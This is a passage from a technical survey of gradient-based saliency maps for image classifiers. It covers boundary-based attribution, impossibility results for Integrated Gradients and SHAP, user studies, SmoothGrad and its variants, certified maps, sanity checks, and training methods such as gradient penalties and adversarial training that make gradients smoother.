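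BSM's justification has a gap when there are several classes. The boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, so its normal is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. BSM leaves out the competing class's logit, so its direction can differ from the normal.

Neither method removes the instability in the max example. The nearest boundary point to A is the corner (0.95, 0.95), where the boundary has no single normal, so BSM gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) depending on which side of the crease the search stops. The line from the corner to A stays in the region where x1 is larger, so BIG gives (0.06, 0) at A and (0, 0.06) at B. The displacement from A to the corner works much better, because lowering x1 by 0.06 and x2 by 0.05 reaches the boundary, and the displacement from B is nearly the same, at 0.05 and 0.06.

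The image experiments used 1,500 ImageNet images whose objects have human-drawn bounding boxes. On an ordinary ResNet50, BIG scored 0.38 on a measure of overlap with the box, and the other methods scored between 0.33 and 0.35. BIG put 54% of its total attribution inside the box, about the same as SmoothGrad with 55%. BSM scored 0.33 and 47% on these measures, the same as the plain gradient. So moving the gradient to the boundary did not improve either score by itself, and the improvement came with averaging over more of the surrounding regions.

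In one photograph of two dogs labelled "Labrador retriever", Integrated Gradients highlighted a different dog depending on whether the baseline was black or white. BIG, which doesn't require the user to choose a baseline, gave more weight to the black dog, and an experiment that altered the image supported this result.

Bounding boxes show whether a map lands on the object, not whether a user could predict a change in the decision. Another difficulty with using the nearest boundary is that, in ordinary image classifiers, it usually lies an imperceptible step away, which is why attacks succeed. Its normal therefore describes a change that no one would make on purpose. Wang and colleagues found that plain gradients came much closer to BSM in networks trained to resist such attacks. The average distance between the two maps was 8.48 on an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.41 on the one trained most strongly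 to resist attacks, although shorter gradients alone would also reduce this distance.

### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Integrated Gradients can be worse than the plain gradient for questions about a model's behaviour near an input, even though it covers the whole distance from a baseline and the plain gradient measures only an infinitesimal slope. SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over the possible orders of adding them, can also be worse than the plain gradient for these questions.

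The proof covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model.

A user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's chances of giving the right answer when the output falls and when it rises, each taken for the least favourable model. For every possible rule,

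specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing already achieves this. A coin flip has 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" has 1 on one and 0 on the other.

The result assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the δ-neighbourhood, as a black image or a training set normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave as specified inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear shapes outside it. This second assumption holds for ReLU networks of moderate size but not for linear models, whose scores are reliable.

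An example with one feature shows why the theorem is true. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). One model is f(x) = x. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both give the feature a score of 1, but raising the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. More generally, a function can be changed far from the input to produce any score without changing its behaviour near the input.

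The saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is another case. At x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1, but moving x by half a unit in either direction doesn't change the output.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can use it to perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive features if the changes are small enough. But the gradient doesn't show how small the changes must be, which was the problem at A.

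Like most impossibility results, this one concerns the worst case and may not describe trained networks, but two further results weaken that objection. In a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time on average. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction would raise the output and whether the feature mattered at all.

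SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs around the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was near chance. The image test was hard, however, because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a map.

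Experts do make the inference that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP estimates) had no effect on the trials' measure of patient survival.

Their alternative is to ask the network directly. If its output changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature, n random trials within δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

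1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report an effect that isn't there. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000 trials. In the max example, evaluating the network once at (0.90, 1.00) would have corrected the reader's mistake, and a few more evaluations would have shown that both features must fall.

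### Whether real users are misled

All of this assumes that people use a map's scores to judge how the model's output would respond to input changes of practical size. In experiments with users, researchers have usually tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output on new inputs or choose the better of two models, rather than whether people interpret the scores this way.

The largest experiment on maps is in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). They gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 people for each of three tasks. Each person saw five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the network's output on seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice. One control group saw maps that showed what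 is visually striking in the image and did not depend on the network.

In the husky task, the network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, and the maps could reveal this. The leaf task used two plant families that laypeople can't easily distinguish. The fox task used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet network often confused. The table gives accuracy relative to that of people who saw no maps, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

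| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Maps can help, but not reliably. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit in two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. More faithful maps, as measured by deleting the highest-scoring pixels, were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful.

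Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show only where the network is sensitive. A bright patch on an animal's ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape, colour or size matters. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. If the researchers are right, a perfectly stable map would have failed on the foxes too.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels. The maps helped people notice some of the image features that the network used and predict its output better than a group without maps, but people who saw the maps were still right only 60.7% of the time.

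Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested feature scores shown as bar charts instead of heat maps. Each of their 796 participants chose ten times between two models that predicted Airbnb prices, trying to pick the one that would be more accurate in practice. The scores came from SHAP, from the weights of two kinds of linear model, or from a random number generator.

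People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores, 54.8% with random scores, and 50.9% and 54.2% with the linear models. On the dataset with more features, people who saw random scores chose correctly 60.2% of the time, apparently because some of them picked the model with the lower displayed error. This makes SHAP's 69.5% on that dataset less impressive. Dinu and colleagues concluded that the explanations were marginally useful and sometimes led to worse decisions.

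Counterfactual explanations, unlike feature importance scores, state how far a change has to go. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared the two by randomly assigning people to see no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with one specific changed value, or a counterfactual with an interval of values. Only the intervals significantly improved understanding of the model over no explanation. The study didn't use gradient maps, but its result fits the max example, where a range would have prevented the reader's mistake by showing that the decision at A stays the same for every value of x1.

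*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of actual understanding. We would expect this gap if people read more into explanations than they contain, but it could have other causes, such as explanations that are pleasant to look at and carry little information.

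These experiments all compared methods that differ in sharpness, noise and faithfulness as well as stability, so they don't show that steadier maps caused SmoothGrad's good results. Rong and colleagues left robustness to future user studies. The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of instability. It interviewed 20 experienced learning scientists about how inconsistent explanations can become before people lose trust in them. However, its explanations differed because the networks had different random starting weights, not because the inputs differed slightly, and the interviews concerned trust.

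The claim that unstable maps make people mispredict a model's behavior is plausible but untested. To test it directly, researchers could give two groups the same network and images, show one group steady maps and the other maps that change between near-identical images, and ask both groups how a specific edit to an image would change the prediction.

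## Averaging gradients to remove noise, and what is lost

If a gradient fluctuates between nearly identical inputs, its average over many such inputs should be steadier than its value at any one of them. *SmoothGrad* made this the standard way to clean up a saliency map. The average takes only a few lines of code and has an exact mathematical meaning, but it is the gradient of a different function from the network being explained.

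### The SmoothGrad algorithm

To explain the logit of class c at an input x:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the logit at each copy.
4. Average the n gradients.

As a formula,

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S_c(x + z_k)

where each z_k is a fresh sample of the noise. For ImageNet photographs and the Inception v3 network, *SmoothGrad* recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 255, this is 26 to 51, or three to six times the size of the random perturbations with which Ghorbani and colleagues disturbed their maps. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, give the default number of copies as 50. The method then takes 50 times as long as a plain gradient map, and the random error in the average shrinks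 only as 1/√n.

*SmoothGrad* based its case for averaging on one observation. The derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal along a short line of images, even though the two ends of the line looked the same to a person and the network classified every image correctly. The averaged maps looked more coherent to the eye than plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps, especially for objects on a uniform background.

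Some of the visual improvement in published maps comes from how people display them. A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps these outliers, the map can look almost entirely black.

### The function that the average explains

Let S_σ(x) be the network's average logit over noisy copies of x:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + z)] = ∫ S(u) p(u − x) du

This is the convolution of the logit with the Gaussian density p. Differentiating both sides gives

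∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + z)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. The identity also holds for ReLU networks, because they are continuous and a random copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. As the number of copies grows, SmoothGrad therefore converges to the gradient of the smoothed model S_σ.

In the max example with σ = 0.1, x1 is still the larger feature in 52.8% of the noisy copies of A = (1.01, 1.00). The average gradient is therefore (0.528, 0.472) at A and (0.472, 0.528) at B = (1.00, 1.01). Between these two points, the gradient changes by 100 times as much as the input without smoothing, and by 5.6 times as much with it. More generally, if a model's output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves, its smoothed gradient never changes by more than about 0.8L/σ times that distance, so doubling σ halves the limit.

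The smoothed model's output at A is about 1.062, while the real model's is 1.01. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus at β = 10 had a similar effect. This difference can change the predicted class. Suppose again that the other class has a constant logit of 0.95. At (0.90, 0.90), the real model's logit for the first class is 0.90, so it predicts the other class, but the smoothed model's logit is 0.956, so it still predicts the first. The map is now stable, but it describes a function whose decision boundary differs from the real model's.

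The map (0.528, 0.472) is also close to the hypothetical (0.5, 0.5) map. Both give the right decision in only two of the four test cases, and they are the same two.

The ranking of the two features still reverses between A and B, and with a limited number of copies, the order at each point depends partly on chance. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad wrongly ranks x2 above x1 at A about 30% of the time. It would need about 1,200 copies to get the order right in 97.5% of runs.

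### Signs, absolute values and squares

Derivatives for the same pixel can be positive in some noisy copies and negative in others, and averaging cancels them. Many programs show absolute values, partly because the sign often depends on the lighting. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have opposite gradients for the same class. Taking the absolute value after averaging discards only the sign, but taking it before averaging prevents the cancellation, and the result is no longer the gradient of S_σ.

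The function f = 0.2 sin(10x1) + x2 shows the difference. Its first term is a ripple that changes the output by at most 0.2 in either direction but is steep at (0, 0).

| Noise level σ | Average gradient | Average absolute gradient | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 0.1 | (1.21, 1) | (1.39, 1) | (2.27, 1) |
| 0.2 | (0.27, 1) | (1.27, 1) | (2.00, 1) |

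The signed average gradually removes the ripple as noise increases, and at σ = 0.2 it ranks x2 above x1. The other two averages rank x1 higher however much noise is added, because the ripple's steep slopes add to them even though those slopes produce no net change in the output.

Cancellation can also hide a feature that matters. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the signed average is zero at every noise level, although moving x in either direction raises the output. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) make the general point in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that when noise is symmetric around the input, the signed average contains no information about the part of the function that is also symmetric around it. They prefer squared gradients for this reason. On ImageNet, squaring improved the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.179 to 0.157 for SmoothGrad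 and from 0.182 to 0.168 for Integrated Gradients.

Averaging squared gradients can identify important pixels better than SmoothGrad's plain average, but the result does not show whether changing a pixel would raise or lower the output. It is also not the gradient of the smoothed model, so it loses the interpretation that justified SmoothGrad.

### Averaging something else

Several methods keep the random sampling but change what they perturb or what they report.

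**VarGrad** adds the same noise as SmoothGrad but reports the variance of each feature's gradient instead of its mean. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, analysed both methods with Taylor expansions. For a small σ and a smooth function, the leading term of VarGrad's score for feature i is

σ² (H_i1² + H_i2² + … + H_id²)

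where H is the input Hessian. The gradient at x does not appear in it. For a linear model such as 3x1 + x2, VarGrad gives both features a score of zero. In the max example with σ = 0.1, it gives both features 0.249 at A and again at B, so it is perfectly stable but cannot tell the features apart. A bright pixel in a VarGrad map marks a place where the gradient is unsteady. Seo and colleagues note that these maps tend to be particularly sparse, which makes it tempting to read them as maps of importance.

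Their result for SmoothGrad is more debatable. The expansion begins

∇S + (σ²/2) ∇(H_11 + H_22 + … + H_dd) + …

and continues with still higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues found no term in it that smooths the gradient, and concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. But by the convolution identity, the whole sum is the smoothed gradient, so the missing term is no evidence against smoothing. The expansion also requires derivatives that a ReLU network lacks. At A, every derivative of max(x1, x2) beyond the first is zero, so the series would give (1, 0) instead of the correct (0.528, 0.472). They reply that smooth functions can approximate such networks, but a close approximation has enormous higher derivatives near each kink, and the first few terms then say little about the sum.

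**NoiseGrad** perturbs the network's weights instead of the input. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) multiply every weight by a random number close to 1, compute the map, repeat this about ten times and average the maps. They choose the noise level that cuts accuracy's margin over guessing by about 5%, so a ten-class network with 90% accuracy would drop to 86%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, each at half its usual level.

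The methods were tested on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so that the correct region was known. Robustness here is the largest change in the map under small perturbations, so lower is better. For the other measures, higher is better.

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
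| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

FusionGrad maps were about five times steadier than plain gradients, but faithfulness hardly rose. The maps became less sparse, so a viewer has more highlighted pixels to look at. NoiseGrad computes the exact gradient of a different model, the average of many copies of the network with a little noise added to their weights.

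**SmoothTaylor** connects SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* replaces the single distant baseline with many nearby ones, z_1 to z_R, made by adding Gaussian noise to x. It applies a first-order Taylor expansion from each of them to x and averages the terms for each feature:

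SmoothTaylor_i(x) = (1/R) Σ_r (x_i − z_ri) × ∂S(z_r)/∂x_i

With Gaussian noise, this is a special case of SmoothGrad that averages the gradient times the displacement. The paper reports sharper and less noisy maps than those from Integrated Gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images with two networks.

As R grows, the formula's score for feature i approaches −σ² times the second derivative of S_σ with respect to that feature. In a linear model, this limit is zero for every feature because the displacements cancel. Zero is reasonable as a measure of how the output at x differs from the average output nearby, since the two are equal in a linear model. But it would seem strange to a user who wants to know which features the prediction depends on.

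### Choosing the noise level

The noise level σ has no correct value, and the choice can reverse the ranking of features, as it did for the rippled function. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* explains this trade-off in terms of shattered gradients. With too little noise, the copies fall into too few linear regions for the fluctuations to cancel, while with too much, they are so far from x that their gradients have little to do with it. The paper proposes searching for the best σ for each image and reports large improvements. However, the search optimises the map's sensitivity or its smoothness, and the paper judges maps by these same two properties, so some improvement is guaranteed.

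Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the effect of σ as a band-pass filter, which keeps a middle range of frequencies and weakens everything above and below. Frequency here refers to how quickly the output goes up and down as a pixel's value changes. FORGrad filters something else, the pattern of scores across the image. For a ripple sin(mx), taking the derivative multiplies the size of the ripple by m, and averaging over noise multiplies it by e^(−m²σ²/2). The product

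m × e^(−m²σ²/2)

is largest at m = 1/σ. A plain gradient exaggerates the finest ripples, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 favours ripples with m near 10. Two users who choose different noise levels are looking at different components of the same network, and their maps can contradict each other without either containing a mistake.

Most of their analysis concerns squared gradients, for which they derive a similar filter. The derivation cannot be exact, because for Gaussian noise its formula does not depend on the input being explained and so would give every image the same map. It also fails on the rippled function, where the squared score for x1 levels off at 2 instead of falling towards zero. The practical observation still holds, since their squared SmoothGrad maps for a ResNet-50 visibly change with σ.

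They propose two remedies. One selects the noise level that best matches the classifier's frequencies, and the other, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over all noise levels from 0 to 1. Either rule would give two users the same map, but neither can establish which frequencies matter to the decision. On ImageNet, the deletion scores were 0.187 and 0.169, worse than the 0.157 of squared SmoothGrad at the usual 10% noise. They report that the tuned level did help on a dataset of food photographs.

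Bansal and colleagues measured how maps respond to such settings on 1,735 ImageNet images. SmoothGrad maps were highly sensitive to the noise level and also changed as the number of copies rose from 50 to 800. Over that range, the pixel-by-pixel change was more than five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for a version trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Dataset-wide average accuracy scores did not reveal this sensitivity, so a method can score well on a benchmark even when its individual maps are unreliable.

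Bansal and colleagues also found that as the number of copies increased, SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became more like the plain gradient map of the adversarially trained network, with structural similarity rising from 0.52 to 0.74 in one case. They warn that this could mislead users, because the two networks are different. But structural similarity is low between any two noisy maps, so removing noise from one could also raise it when the networks do rely on similar pixels. The result justifies caution when comparing networks, but it does not prove that smoothing erases their differences.

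### Noisy copies are unusual inputs

In high dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies are close to the input, although they are meant to represent its neighbourhood. Gaussian noise in d features has a typical length of σ√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.15, this is about 58. Nearly all copies lie at about that distance from the image, so the method averages gradients over a thin shell around it. By comparison, changing every pixel value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale moves the image by only 12.

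Networks are rarely trained on images this noisy. Bykov and colleagues found that the recommended noise level pushed some noisy copies across the decision boundary and significantly reduced accuracy, so some of the averaged gradients come from images that the network misclassifies. They suspect that SmoothGrad works because the copies near the boundary supply a strong signal about where the decision changes. This hypothesis inspired NoiseGrad, but NoiseGrad's success is equally consistent with the simpler idea that averaging removes fluctuations.

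Sarpong and Commey list perturbations that produce unrealistic data as a common failure mode of attribution methods, and recommend that studies state which perturbations they used. For SmoothGrad, that would mean reporting the number of noisy copies, the scale of the pixel values and σ. Reporting the network's accuracy on the noisy copies would be just as useful, because it shows whether the network can still handle them.

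### Stability against fidelity

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) studied how increasing σ affects the stability and fidelity of a map. Stability here means that networks trained on different samples of data give similar maps for the same image, and fidelity means closeness to the unsmoothed map. Stability between nearby inputs is a different property, but averaging affects it in a similar way.

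The instability has a proven upper limit that falls as σ increases, and the loss of fidelity has one that grows in proportion to σ. The second limit relies on smooth activation functions. It does not hold in the max example, where an input close enough to the crease has a plain gradient of (1, 0) and a smoothed gradient of about (0.5, 0.5), a difference of 0.71, however small σ is.

To test the trade-off, they divided ImageNet into two halves, trained a ResNet50 on each and compared the two networks' maps. As σ rose, the distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily, while the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grew. Distance alone exaggerates the gain in agreement, because averaging also makes gradients shorter, and two short vectors are close together whatever their directions. Structural similarity and pixel overlap are better evidence. Pixel overlap is the number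 of pixels in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 500 of either. Each cell in the table below shows the value before and after smoothing with σ = 0.15 and 100 copies.

| Networks compared | Map | Structural similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different data | Plain gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different data | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
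| Two ResNet50s, different data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Plain gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most comparisons, including those with Swin-T, a transformer. But the two ResNet50s, with an overlap of 0.122, share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Structural similarity changed less consistently and fell for two of the pairs in the table.

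Fidelity here means closeness to the plain gradient map, which is different from faithfulness to the network. If the fine detail in the plain map is mostly an artefact, a map that departs from it may be a better guide to the prediction. In Muzellec and colleagues' tests on ResNet50, SmoothGrad scored slightly higher than the plain gradient for faithfulness. Ye and Farnia suggest choosing σ by purpose, with stability mattering more for using a network to learn about the world and fidelity mattering more for debugging one network's mistake.

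*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also treats smoothing as replacing the model with a surrogate. It describes averaging over perturbations as low-pass filtering, and uses the plain gradient as the reference because it shows the network's behaviour without the surrogate's filtering.

### When noise moves the features

Averaging works best when noise changes the size of the scores but not their location. If the noise moves the scores around, averaging blurs them. Essafouri and colleagues found this problem in their weather model, where noise in the wind field shifted the high scores by several grid cells but barely affected the forecast.

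Suppose one noisy copy gives a map with a single bright spot at position 10, and another gives a map with the same spot at position 14. Their ordinary average has two spots, each half as bright. With 20 copies, the average becomes a smear. WassersteinGrad, which Essafouri and colleagues propose, instead finds the map with the smallest sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the copies' maps. A Wasserstein distance measures the work needed to reshape one map into another, as if each were a pile of sand. For the two spots, the result is one spot at position 12.

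WassersteinGrad was tested on 100 episodes of heavy rain around Paris. In one-hour forecasts, its pattern of scores changed about 21 times less under perturbation than SmoothGrad's, by one measure, and the computation took about twice as long. Faithfulness improved much less. In five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

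As in the NoiseGrad results, steadiness improves greatly and faithfulness improves little or not at all. The example of the two spots suggests that the combined map can highlight a place where the forecast is not sensitive at all, since neither copy gave position 12 a high score. The method also discards the signs of the gradients. A variant restores them by multiplying the result by the plain gradient, but this brings back some dependence on the unsmoothed map. The evidence comes from one forecasting model, and no test has yet shown whether the same displacement occurs with ordinary photographs.

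### Certified maps

Smoothing can also provide a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, a program classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If one of two labels wins with probability p, no perturbation shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this idea to saliency maps. They reduce each map to its most important pixels, so that every pixel has a label, and then certify the labels one by one. Since the procedure needs only the finished maps, it works with any attribution method, and they evaluated it with 12 methods on five ImageNet models.

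In the max example, let the label be the feature with the larger gradient. At A with σ = 0.1, the label is x1 with probability 0.528, which certifies a radius of 0.007. This is exactly the distance to the crease, where the gradient jumps. At C = (1.20, 1.00), the probability is 0.921 and the certified radius is 0.14, again the distance to the crease. The certificate distinguishes the fragile explanation at A from the stable one at C, which an ordinary smoothed map does not do.

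For images, the guaranteed distances are short. With σ = 0.15, a pixel that keeps its label in 999 of 1,000 copies has a certified radius of about 0.46, while the perturbations that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed can be up to 12 long. More noise extends the radius but makes the votes closer and the copies less realistic. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, so the map of the original input can still change within the certified radius. Anani and colleagues report that their certified maps are faithful as well as robust, but certification does not guarantee faithfulness.

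### Clean maps and the sanity checks

A map may look clean for reasons unrelated to the network. *SmoothGrad* warns that when a map is multiplied by the image, an edge in the photograph can appear in the result even if the gradients have no edge there. Multiplying random scores by the pixel values would also produce a recognisable picture.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the 2018 paper that showed guided backpropagation failing a test that randomises a network's weights, also includes a test that randomises the training labels. This second test trains a network on random labels, which the network can only memorise, and checks that its maps differ from those of a properly trained network. According to Ye and Farnia, SmoothGrad passes the sanity checks.

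Later critics disputed how much passing or failing the test means. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* argues that when maps are compared by structural similarity, a noisy method can pass just by being noisy. It also argues that when only the top layers are random, the channels with the strongest activations below them still tend to contribute strongly to the output, so a good explanation should not change completely. Both objections imply that the test is harsher on clean maps than on noisy ones. They make SmoothGrad's pass more convincing, since it cannot rely on noise as much as the plain gradient can, and they weaken the case against some of the methods that failed.

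Smoothing does not fix a faulty base method. *SmoothGrad* reports that averaging makes guided backpropagation maps look better, but if each map hardly depends on the model's weights, their average hardly depends on them either.

The checks also miss a problem with heavy smoothing. As σ grows, the noisy copies of any two inputs become harder to tell apart, and so do their average gradients. In the max example with σ = 10, the map at C is (0.506, 0.494), although the plain gradient there is (1, 0). Every input near C gets almost the same map. This map would still change if someone randomised the network's weights, so it would pass the test. It would also be extremely stable, but it would contain almost no information about the input. Ye and Farnia leave the effect of σ on the sanity checks to future work. It would be useful to also check that the maps of clearly different inputs remain different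 after smoothing.

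## Training models whose gradients are smoother

Averaging explains a blurred version of the network without changing the network itself. The alternative is to train the network so that its plain gradient is steady enough to use directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that attackers use raw gradients to fool a network. Smoothing away the scores of background pixels may therefore hide the network's sensitivity to them. They suspected that the need for smoothing was a sign of a problem with the network.

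### Penalising the gradient

Their method adds a penalty to the training loss L:

L(x) + λ ‖∇L(x)‖²

The gradient is with respect to the input, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the idea in 1992 as double backpropagation. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

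The penalty acts on the slope and limits curvature only indirectly. If the gradient is never longer than G, the gradients at two inputs can differ by at most 2G, but the pattern of the map can still change. If we multiply max(x1, x2) by 0.1, the gradient becomes (0.1, 0) at A and (0, 0.1) at B. The absolute change is ten times smaller, but the nonzero entry still moves from x1 to x2, and the maps look as different as before when rescaled for display.

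Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the penalised networks had smoother and more intuitive gradients on small images such as digits, but they made no quantitative claim. Their pilot study with 11 people tested whether the networks' mistakes on altered images seemed reasonable. It did not test whether people could read the gradient maps.

Gradient penalties later gained a reputation for working poorly on large datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attributed much of the problem to the ReLU. They trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with a penalty on the absolute values of the loss gradient. The ReLU version reached 16.9% accuracy, or 6.8% under attack. A version with GeLU, a smooth activation function of similar shape, reached 60.3% and 30.0%, close to the results of adversarial training. They argue that a ReLU network's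 gradient jumps at the kinks, which makes the penalty's derivatives unreliable for training.

### Penalising curvature

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, by Wang and colleagues, penalises curvature directly. Its smooth surface regularisation adds to the training loss a constant multiple of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. To first order, this eigenvalue limits how far a small input perturbation can move the gradient.

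A ReLU network's logits have a Hessian of zero away from the kinks, so they use a formula for the Hessian of the loss:

H = W (diag(p) − p pᵀ) Wᵀ

The columns of W are the gradients of the logits, and p is the list of class probabilities. All the curvature in this formula comes from the softmax. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the difference between the two logit gradients. The method therefore in effect penalises slope, mostly where the network is uncertain. In the max example with a rival logit of 0.95, the eigenvalue at A is about 0.25. It would be the same if the network just computed x1, which has no crease.

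The method still made maps harder to attack. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it protected the maps about as well as adversarial training did, and sometimes better. Another penalty, designed for Integrated Gradients, protected them best but made training much slower and reduced accuracy much more.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measure curvature over a finite step instead:

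‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² / h²

where z is a direction and h is the step size. This penalty can detect a kink, because it compares gradients on both sides. Their method concentrates on directions in which the curvature is likely to be high. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%, slightly above the 79.4% for adversarial training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed version that the network finds especially hard. An attack searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while changing no pixel value by more than ε, and the network then learns from the result. For a small δ, the loss on the perturbed image is about

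L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The attack exploits both the slope and any upward curvature of the loss, so training against it should reduce both. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked the effect on curvature by computing the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 test images, using a finite step to include the effect of the kinks. Further training on attacked images sharply reduced the curvature on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers.

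It also brought the gradient closer to the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine of the angle between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation in that direction then mostly rescales the gradient, as in the one-layer model, and largely preserves the pattern of scores.

The slope term also helps explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse maps. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which adds about

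ε (|∂L/∂x_1| + … + |∂L/∂x_d|)

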